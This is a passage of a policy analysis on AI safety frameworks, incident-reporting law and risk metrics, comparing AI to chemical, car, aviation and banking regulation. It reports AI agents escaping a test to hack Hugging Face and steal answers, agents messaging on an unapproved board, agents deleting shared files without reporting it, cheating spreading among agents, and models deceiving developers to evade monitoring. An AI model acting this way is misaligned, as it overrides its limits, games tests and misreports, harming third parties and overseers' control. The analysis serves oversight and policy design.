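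A redline would meet the proposed duty automatically, and it works well for small revisions. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, its written summaries left two of the five material changes unclear, while the redline marked all five. A redline is much less useful for a rewrite, where almost every line is new. For a rewrite, the developer would need a table listing each old commitment beside its replacement, or beside "removed". For version 3.0, that table would have had 86 rows, which is long but shorter than what the policy's critics would need to produce for themselves. Including both texts also matters because the company and its critics may disagree about whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment, as the word "sharpened" shows.

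The most serious objection is that the duty would penalize the companies that promise most. A developer with 70 precise commitments would have to publish an embarrassing list of changes whenever it learned something, while one with ten vague commitments would have little to report. Lawyers would notice this and might make future frameworks vaguer. No study has tested the size of this effect. The drawback is real, but readers can spot a vague framework more easily than a precise one that has been weakened. Regulators could reduce the problem by setting a minimum level of detail for the ten topics that SB 53 already requires.

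The most useful part of the accounting rule is that it shows the effect of a change, which a list of changed words would leave out. A developer that replaces a test or a threshold should apply both the old and the new one to its next model and publish both results. Had JPMorgan done the equivalent, its investors would have seen $129 million beside $67 million in April. Anthropic's readers would learn whether a model that falls short of the new research threshold would have crossed the old one. If this is impossible, for instance because a test has leaked into the training data, the developer could explain why, as companies do when they can't recast their accounts. One round of double reporting would usually be enough, and it should take little extra work because the developer already has the old test.

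Auditors who check a developer against its own framework, as those in Illinois will, would need the same information. A developer could loosen its framework shortly before an audit and pass a test it would otherwise have failed.

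## Incident reporting

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, whereas model cards and safety frameworks describe what a developer expects to happen. Companies usually write incident reports when they would prefer to fix the problem quietly.

A law that requires incident reports has five parts, each of which has failed in some industry. A school's duty to tell parents about accidents illustrates them. The trigger is the kind of accident that must be reported, such as any blow to the head. The deadline is how soon the school must call. The recipient is whoever it calls, and the confidentiality rules determine whether other parents find out. Follow-up is what happens afterwards, such as a second call if the child gets worse or an inspection of the climbing frame.

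### DuPont and the duty to report knowledge

Most incident laws require a report only after an event has occurred. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the main American law on industrial chemicals, a company must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk, even if no one has fallen ill.

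DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. According to the EPA, the company found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers in 1981 and learned that at least one of them had passed it to her fetus. In the 1980s it also found PFOA in the local drinking water. The EPA received the blood results in 2001, from a lawyer who was suing DuPont. In 2005 the company settled with the EPA, agreeing to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability. A panel of scientists later found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

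The reporting trigger covered what DuPont knew, but DuPont itself decided which information met it, and no outsider saw the results it chose not to send.

Even so, a duty to report known risks would fill a gap in California's SB 53. Suppose tests in March show that a model due for release in September gives a novice real help with making a pathogen. SB 53 doesn't count a test result as an incident, so the developer wouldn't have to file an incident report. The public would learn of the result from the model card in September, though the state might learn of it earlier from a confidential summary of risks from internal use. Under a rule like the chemicals law, the developer would have to tell the state in March.

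### General Motors and the five-day clock

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small General Motors (GM) cars could slip out of the "run" position if the driver's knee bumped the key or a heavy key ring pulled on it. The engine would then stall, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. An engineer approved the switch in 2002 although it turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. GM did not begin recalling the cars until February 2014. Its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

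GM hired Anton Valukas to find out why its ignition switch recall took so long. His 2014 report describes departments that each held part of the answer. Engineers knew by 2005 that the cars could stall, but treated this as a customer convenience issue. The staff who investigated airbag failures didn't know that the airbags switched off when the key moved. A Wisconsin state trooper made the connection in 2007, but GM didn't use his report, which it had on file. In 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch had approved a stronger one without giving it a new part number, so investigators couldn't see why newer cars had stopped failing. An expert working for a victim's family found the difference in 2013 by comparing old and new switches.

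For most of that time, federal rules required carmakers to send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regular early-warning data on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty repairs, and to report a safety defect within five working days of determining that one existed. The five days did not begin while no department could see the whole defect, and GM was slow to determine that a defect existed even when some staff could see it. In a 2015 agreement with prosecutors, the company admitted concealing the defect from NHTSA starting around spring 2012.

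NHTSA did receive the early-warning data, but its follow-up failed. In 2007 an official proposed looking into why airbags in these cars were not inflating, but colleagues decided the pattern was too weak to justify an investigation. The agency also had the trooper's report in its files.

Under SB 53, the reporting period starts when the developer "discovers" an incident, which could cause the same problem. One team may notice odd network traffic while another sees a surprisingly good test score, and neither would think it had discovered an incident. A law could instead start the period when anyone at the company knows facts that would lead a reasonable person to suspect an incident. That would give managers a reason to make sure such facts reach someone who can put them together.

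### The SEC's four-day cyber rule

Under the SEC's 2023 rule on cyberattacks, the reporting deadline also depends on a company's own judgment. A company must file a Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that an attack is material, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, conclude that the rule "seems to have worked" in combination with strong enforcement. Companies now disclose attacks faster and in a more comparable form, and appear to spend more on security. They adapted easily because the SEC had published guidance on the subject since 2011. The rule also requires a section on cyber risk in each annual report, so investors can compare what a company promised with what happened.

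Strauss and colleagues give no before-and-after figures, so this is more informed opinion than measurement. Their evidence on AI is firmer. They collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings about AI, made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025, and used a language model to sort them by tone. About two-thirds were positive, and the filings rarely mentioned safety. Most appeared under a voluntary catch-all heading, which suggests that companies did not know where to report AI problems. They propose a dedicated item for AI incidents, triggered when a failure has a meaningful effect on a company's operations, customers, compliance or finances.

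This trigger would work for a bank whose model misprices loans. It would work less well for an escaped model that harms third parties but costs its developer little, because the test still measures effects on the business. It also would not cover a developer with no listed shares, so Strauss and colleagues want Congress to make it harder for large companies to stay private.

Some companies also overused the new heading at first, filing under it before they had decided whether an attack was material. In May 2024 the SEC official in charge of company filings asked them to report such attacks under a different heading, so that investors could tell which attacks were material.

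### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a GM subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

NHTSA required operators of driverless cars to report serious crashes within a day and to update the report ten days later. Cruise met both deadlines, but neither report mentioned that its car had dragged a pedestrian, although staff knew this by the morning after the crash. Cruise also met several state and city agencies that day. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that managers had planned to play a video of the crash in these meetings without explaining it. In some of the meetings, a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and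 nobody from Cruise described what it showed. The firm blamed poor leadership and a preoccupation with proving that the human driver of another car had caused the crash. It did not find that managers had set out to deceive the regulators.

| Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
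| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine, after Cruise admitted filing a false report |

Cruise's fines total about $2.1 million. Losing its permits cost the company far more, because it then took all its driverless cars off the road, and GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

A short deadline makes gaps in a report more likely, since the people writing on the first day may not know much yet. NHTSA's ten-day update was the right remedy, and Cruise would probably have found it harder to omit the dragging if the form had required a description of what the car did after the first impact. SB 53 requires much less than NHTSA did. According to CounselStack, a legal research site that reproduces the statute, the form that the state must provide covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened,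 and whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report but is not required to.

### The FDA's unpublished reports

American makers of medical devices must report malfunctions, injuries and deaths to the FDA, which puts the reports in a public database that doctors and researchers search for patterns. From the late 1990s the agency let some makers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead. This saved work for the makers and the agency, but the summaries went into a separate internal file.

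In March 2019 the news service Kaiser Health News revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into that file since 2016. The clearest case was surgical staplers, which close wounds inside the body. For 2016, the public database held 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the internal file held nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked the public database would have thought staplers were far more reliable than the FDA knew they were. The agency ended the exemption that year, released records of about 5.7 million incidents, and later tightened its rules on staplers.

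The makers had given the FDA the information it requested, and the FDA kept it confidential. SB 53 deliberately creates a similar risk. The act exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, publishes only an anonymised and aggregated report each year. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If three developers report one incident each, an aggregate that protects their identities will contain little information.

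### What counts as an AI incident

Researchers have not agreed on a definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus as of July 2025, and adopted a working definition that includes both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. SB 53 is much narrower. The statute's definitions, also on CounselStack, list four kinds of critical safety incident:

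- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it, comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

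Only the deception category covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would have no duty under this section to report the theft until it led to an injury. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* shows that the whistleblower part of the same act defines "critical safety incident" more broadly, to include a theft of weights that results in property damage or loss. The same event can therefore be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower provisions but not under the company's reporting requirement.

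New York and Illinois define the term exactly as California does. The European Union's AI Act covers "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Its code of practice sets reporting deadlines by type of harm and also covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model.

| | Deadline for the first report | Follow-up |
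|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Amended report optional |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | The state's new AI office can write further rules |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Update at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

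California's 24-hour notice goes to the authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police, and not necessarily to the Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public can report incidents to the office, but the act requires the office to review only developers' reports, leaving review of the public's reports optional.

### The July 2026 escapes

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the agents responsible were its own. It had been testing the hacking ability of two models, one of them unreleased, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

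The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It adds that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) test these facts against the three state laws in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They rule out the three categories that require actual harm, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. The remaining category, deception, has three conditions.

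1. The models must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They got round its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but outsiders could not tell whether they had tried to hide this.
2. The deception must have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing hacking, but in a closed environment, and apparently did not intend an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met.
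3. The incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. They find this the hardest to satisfy, since a break-in with modest losses is a long way from 50 deaths.

They conclude that the answer is arguably no, and California later took the same view. They mainly criticize the trigger for being circular. An official often needs a detailed report to judge whether a model deceived anyone or whether the risk has risen, but the developer must file the report only if both are already true. Pho notes that the law's author, Scott Wiener, thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own, other than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The model's escape easily counts as acting on its own, though lawyers could still have argued about whether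 it demonstrably increased the risk.

If the reporting trigger had been broader, the length of the deadline would have mattered. If OpenAI learned of the attack on 16 July, a five-day limit would have expired on 21 July, the day of its announcement. New York's 72-hour limit would have expired on 19 July, and California's 15-day limit on 31 July. The EU's code may have applied, because OpenAI has signed it and it covers cyberattacks. But the code may not cover a research model that nobody in Europe could buy, and the Commission could not enforce the act's duties for such models until August.

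OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the incident in stages. Within days, executives at other AI companies were asking for more detail, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and OpenAI promised a technical report after an internal review. On 28 July it revealed that its models had also compromised accounts on other companies' platforms, according to a letter from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). Even if the incident had been reportable under SB 53, the law would not have required OpenAI to add that fact or warn the other platforms.

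According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, and no California rule required those disclosures either. Outsiders can't tell whether the two companies already knew of the events or went looking after the announcement. Either way, OpenAI's disclosure probably prompted the other two.

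In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had once opposed, to models in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The monitoring duty is the most useful part, since a reporting deadline does not help a developer detect an attack it would otherwise learn about from the victim. But the proposal covers only harm to third parties. A model that tampered with its developer's own safety research, or hid a copy of itself on the developer's servers, would not trigger a report.

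Because SB 53 did not help, the state had to use its general powers. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reported that the Attorney General opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the start of October, as OpenAI was disclosing more incidents. The November suit relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Lecher (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, Attorney General Rob Bonta said that the company had also failed to give detailed information on dozens of other incidents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face incident that its agents had already left the test environment. If that is right, a duty to report harmless escapes might have prevented the one that reached Hugging Face.

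### Aviation's near-miss reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

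The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a confidential system for reporting near misses, and soon asked NASA to run it because pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened, and NASA's analysts remove the names, look for patterns and send out warnings. The FAA does not use the reports to punish anyone unless they involve a crime or an accident. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The system has collected more than two million reports. Accidents must be reported separately, so nobody can use the confidential system to hide a crash.

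Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters. Suppose AI models escape from test environments 20 times a year across the industry, and one escape in 200 causes serious harm. A law that required reports only after serious harm would produce one report every ten years on average, while a law that covered all escapes would produce 20 a year, and officials might notice that half of them involved the same weakness. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that theft of weights, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction should trigger an alert before anyone confirms harm, because there is little time to intervene.

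The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but found few details of how the agreement works. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers report near misses to both government and each other, and that only developers who contribute reports should receive those of others. Details of how a developer trains its models would go only to government, which would give developers less reason to refuse to take part. A developer that found a weakness in a testing tool they share could then warn the others before their models found it too.

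### Too many reports

Whether a wide trigger would overwhelm officials with trivial reports, as critics usually object, depends on which near misses count. If Bonta is right that OpenAI had dozens of other incidents, a dozen developers might file 50 reports each, or 600 a year. Five analysts working 220 days each could spend nearly two days on every report. But a trigger that covered every attempt to get around a restriction would be unworkable. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by the testing organisation METR that models "routinely" tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

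Developers can report minor events in a periodic summary that gives their number and type, and file an individual report for any event that reached an outside system, exposed a model's weights or defeated a monitor. The FDA mistakenly kept such summaries out of public view, and it now publishes those it accepts under a newer programme. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers send a brief notice first and a full account once they have contained the problem, which also answers the complaint that a short deadline takes engineers away from the emergency. Ziosi et al., in the Carnegie guide to SB 53, treat how to sort incident reports as an early design choice for California.

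### Fear of liability

Fear of liability is the harder objection. NASA has no power to punish pilots, but California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, can hold incident reports and pass them on. A lawyer would advise a developer to write as little as the form allows. The July case will strengthen that advice, because the state sued OpenAI four months after the company published an account of its failure. The case is imperfect evidence that disclosure invites lawsuits, since Hugging Face had already made the attack public and the suit concerns how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public. Even so, as Arnold and Llerena point out, voluntary reporting exposes candid companies to more scrutiny than silent ones. Requiring every company to report removes part of that disadvantage.

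The chemicals law offers some evidence on how far leniency helps. In 1991 the EPA offered companies reduced penalties, capped at $1 million each, if they handed over old studies that they should already have reported. They sent in more than 10,000, which suggests both that the offer worked and that much had gone unreported in the law's first 15 years.

Giving companies the same immunity as pilots would go too far. Pilots with immunity still have strong reasons to avoid a crash, but a company with immunity could save money by running risky tests and reporting each incident in time to avoid the penalty. A narrower protection would suit developers better. The state could agree not to seek fines over a near miss that the developer reported promptly and in full. The developer would lose this protection if the event harmed someone, if the report left out a fact the company knew, or if the same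 failure happened again. Cruise would have lost it for leaving out a fact it knew. Victims should keep their right to sue, because they were not party to the agreement.

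## Standardised risk metrics

Even if every developer reported every near miss, officials could not compare two developers that counted them differently. A standardised metric is one that everyone calculates in the same way, which requires a standard to specify five things. The table compares a metric of this kind that car makers already publish with one that AI developers might use.

| What the standard fixes | A car's fuel consumption | Cheating by an AI agent |
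|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Fuel burned while driving | Breaking the rules of a task to complete it |
| Measurement protocol | The same speeds in the same order, in a laboratory | The same tasks, instructions and tools, and the same way of spotting a cheat |
| Unit | Litres per 100 kilometres | Percentage of all runs, or only of successful ones |
| Aggregation | The weight of city and motorway driving in the final figure | The weight of each kind of task |
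| Threshold | The figure above which a tax applies | The figure above which a developer must add safeguards |

If a rule leaves any of the first four to the company, two companies can comply and still publish figures that aren't comparable. Even a standard that specifies all five can measure the wrong thing.

### Banks that rated the same borrowers

A bank's capital ratio is its capital, roughly the owners' money, divided by its assets, with each asset weighted by its risk. The Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, sets the formula and the minimum ratio. But its rules let large banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default and how much the bank would then lose.

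The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) compares how 32 large banks rated the same governments, banks and companies. Because the borrowers were identical, any differences came from the methods of the banks and their supervisors. The committee estimated that these differences would move a capital ratio of 10 percent by no more than one percentage point for 22 of the banks, but by as much as two points in either direction for the most extreme. The estimate is rough because it assumes that each bank rated its other loans of the same kinds in the same way.

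Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a capital ratio of 10 percent. With the same loans and capital, the ratio would be 8 percent under a stricter model that put risk-weighted assets at $125 billion, and 12 percent under a more lenient one that put them at $83 billion.

The banks mostly ranked the borrowers in the same order of risk but disagreed about how risky each one was. The committee thought one reason was that such borrowers rarely default, which leaves little data. AI developers have even less data on catastrophes. Their tests might rank two models' virology knowledge in the same order while their estimates of how much either model raises the risk of an attack differ widely. Rankings would be enough for a customer choosing the safer model, but capability thresholds depend on the level of risk.

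In 2017 the committee agreed to restrict banks' use of their own models for lending to large companies and other banks. It also set a floor, so a bank's own models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard method gives. The floor makes ratios easier to compare but makes some safe banks look riskier than they are.

AI developers could copy the exercise before anyone writes such rules. Each developer would test the same openly available model under its own safety framework and publish the resulting rating. The spread in ratings would show how much of the difference between model cards comes from the testers. Government AI institutes, including those of Singapore and the UK, have already run joint tests of AI agents, mainly to learn about testing methods.

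### BP's injury rate

The oil company BP tracked the number of recordable injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, a metric that met most of the requirements in the table. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, defines this rate for all industries. The rate was very low at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas.

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting one of the refinery's units pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid stood at 158 feet, while the control screen showed about 8 feet. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack, formed a vapour cloud and caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the CSB, the federal board that investigates chemical accidents.

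The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) explained why BP had misread its injury rate. Personal safety is about preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety is about preventing leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and equipment failures, which can cause fires and explosions. BP had become much better at personal safety and mistakenly took its falling injury rates as a sign that it was also managing process safety. It tracked some figures relevant to process safety, but apparently didn't understand or accept what they indicated. The panel noted that other companies also relied on injury rates.

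An injury rate leaves out accidents that hurt nobody. In the years before the explosion, the same vent stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and the liquid in the tower had risen too high in most startups. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated. A count of those events would have been a far better warning than the injury rate.

BP also counted a death the same as any other injury. A refinery with 2,000 workers would have a rate of 1 whether its only injuries in a year were 20 sprained wrists or 20 deaths. OSHA also relied on the rate, concentrating its inspections on workplaces with many injuries. The CSB said this had drawn attention away from rarer catastrophes.

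The oil industry responded with a better metric in 2010, when the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, published a standard that counts leaks above a set size whether or not they hurt anyone. The standard also tracks events that only triggered a safety device. The CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025), as Safety+Health quotes it, lists the tracking of safety indicators among the significant advances since Texas City.

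The nearest AI equivalent of the injury rate is the number of people a developer's models have harmed so far. That number could stay at zero even if the models escaped from test environments dozens of times.

### Three definitions of one danger

The capability thresholds in safety frameworks are already a rough metric. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for models that could help people make biological weapons. The table paraphrases the definitions in their 2025 frameworks.

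| | Whom the model helps | What it takes to cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic background in a relevant field | Meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create a known threat |
| Google DeepMind | Attackers with low to medium resources | Help in set scenarios that adds to the expected harm on a severe scale |

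A model that could guide a biology graduate through growing a known pathogen but not spreading it might cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, so the company also has to estimate how many attackers there are and how often they would succeed. The baseline also matters. OpenAI compares its model with the tools of 2021. A developer that used today's tools as its baseline, including rivals' models, would find that its own model adds much less.

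None of the three definitions quantifies the help a model gives. If 20 percent of novices in a laboratory trial completed a task with a search engine and 30 percent completed it with the model, one developer could call the difference significant and another could require the model to double the success rate, and both would be following their frameworks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate sets of tests for the company's own "High" and "Critical" levels of biological ability, but a reader can't convert the results to Anthropic's scale.

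Training compute is the one AI metric that laws have already standardised. Two developers that trained the same model would report roughly the same number of operations. But like BP's injury rate, compute is easy to compare and only loosely related to danger, so it is more useful for deciding which companies must report than for judging how dangerous their models are.

### Scoring the frameworks

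Another approach is to score the safety frameworks themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

Low marks against the standards of nuclear power are unsurprising in such a young industry, as the researchers accept. Their "peer ceiling" is more useful. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, by doing only what at least one competitor had already promised. The gap between the ceiling and the median was widest in governance, at 75 percent against 20.

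Every company scored below 25 percent on risk tolerance, which requires a company to state the most risk it will accept in terms of probability and severity. The frameworks used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Several also measured risk relative to competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry, because each company could cite the others to justify its own.

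A rubric like this measures what a company has written, not what it does. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and add that scoring involves judgment and that they checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. The total also depends on the weights. Suppose company A scores 80 percent on governance and 20 percent on everything else, while company B scores 40 and 50. If governance counts for half, A leads by 50 to 45. If it counts for a quarter, B leads by 47.5 to 35. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 individual scores, which at least lets a reader who disagrees with the weights recalculate the result.

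### Measured rates of misconduct

A third kind of metric comes from running the models and counting how often they misbehave. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from the company's own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system instead of doing the job. The tracker reports the rate for 20 models as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

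| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The cheating rate is the closest thing AI has to a fuel consumption figure. One tester applies the same protocol, unit and method of averaging to every model, and the only thing missing is a threshold above which a rate counts as too high. The figures also show how much developers can reduce cheating. The rates of two Google models differ by a factor of nearly eight, so cheating is not simply an unavoidable result of using AI agents.

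Testers working separately can report very different rates under the same name. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three measurements of cheating on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found cheating in 0.3 percent of test logs, while another study found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs. Kouremetis, who used 22 models and checked every transcript, found it in 37.1 percent of successful runs.

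Part of that spread comes from using different denominators. The models in Kouremetis's study passed 41.5 percent of attempts and solved 26.1 percent without cheating, so successful cheats made up 15.4 percent of all attempts. A developer could report the same runs as 15.4 percent of attempts or 37.1 percent of passes. The rest of the spread comes from the choice of models and how thoroughly testers looked for cheating. NIST cautions that its figures reflect what its current tool detects and are not an absolute claim about any model.

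Even a well-defined rate is only an estimate. If a tester sees 8 cases of cheating in 1,000 independent runs, the rate is 0.8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.4 to 1.6 percent. One case in 125 runs gives the same rate but an interval of about 0.1 to 4.4 percent, so a rate means little without the number of runs. Repeating a scenario reduces this uncertainty less than adding a new one, because a model that cheats once in a scenario will probably do so again.

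The tracker's intervals are wide. Faisal reports that the one for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The measured rate for Gemini 4 Neon, 8.0 percent, lies just outside that range but is also uncertain, so the order of those two models isn't certain. The gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large for chance to explain.

A small rate can still mean many incidents. If customers gave an agent 100,000 tasks a day and it cheated in 0.8 percent of them, it would cheat 800 times a day. With the interval from the larger sample, the daily count could be between 400 and 1,600.

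### What the rate leaves out

Gray Swan's figure gives the same weight to a trivial shortcut and a disastrous one, as BP's did to a sprain and a death. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a serious case in a hacking test that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own test systems, setting off a security alert. A table of rates would count that run as one cheat, the same as a run in which a model looked up the answer online.

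Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents of agent misconduct that users described in public posts. A language model classified 40.7 percent as negligible and 3.4 percent as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. If the 800 daily cases had the same mix, about 27 would be severe. This is probably an overestimate, because people seldom post about harmless mistakes, and nobody has verified the reports. Accounting for severity can reverse a ranking based on the number of incidents. A model that cheats 800 times a day with 1 percent of cases severe does less serious damage than one that cheats 400 times with 5 percent severe.

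Averaging over scenarios also hides how the cheating is distributed among them. A rate of 4 percent over 25 scenarios could come from an agent that cheats in one of every 25 runs of each scenario, or from one that always cheats in a single scenario and never in the others. A company that wanted an agent for that scenario would need to know which. Combining several dangers into one score would hide still more. Google's newest models did worse than OpenAI's on cheating, but Faisal reports that they were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads.

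The rate also describes only behaviour in the test, so the earlier problem of models that recognise tests applies here too. Agents may also behave differently in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents rarely cheated alone, but most cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 percent did when the shared record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On a fresh problem, with no teammates' work to copy, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

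Suppose 100 agents share a workspace and each has a 0.8 percent chance of cheating unprompted. The chance that at least one cheats is 55 percent. If the others then behaved like Vaid's agents, most would follow, and the group's cheating rate would be many times the published figure. Large groups of agents are already common. Faisal writes that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board.

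### Whether to standardise now

Opponents of early standards argue that the measures are too immature to write into rules. Cheating, for example, undermines other metrics. A model that steals the answers to a hacking test appears better at hacking than it is, and AISI says that cheating can invalidate an evaluation entirely. AISI treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor misses some cases. A legal limit based on such figures would favour the developer with the least sensitive detector.

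Companies would also learn to optimise for the metric. BP directed its safety campaigns and rewards at personal safety, and got a low injury rate. In Kouremetis's study, warning models not to cheat reduced the share that cheated from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. A developer could therefore cut its published cheating rate by three-quarters by adding to the test instructions a warning that its customers never use. A developer could also train a model on the test tasks. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private to prevent this, but outsiders can't judge whether those tasks are sensible.

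A weak standard may be worse than none if it makes poor practice look respectable. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes this criticism of AEF-1, an early standard that sets minimum conditions for calling an AI evaluation independent. He objects, for instance, that evaluators must disclose whether a competitor of the company under test owns them, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. This is one critic's reading, and the sponsors can revise the standard, but a company that has met a published minimum has little reason to do more.

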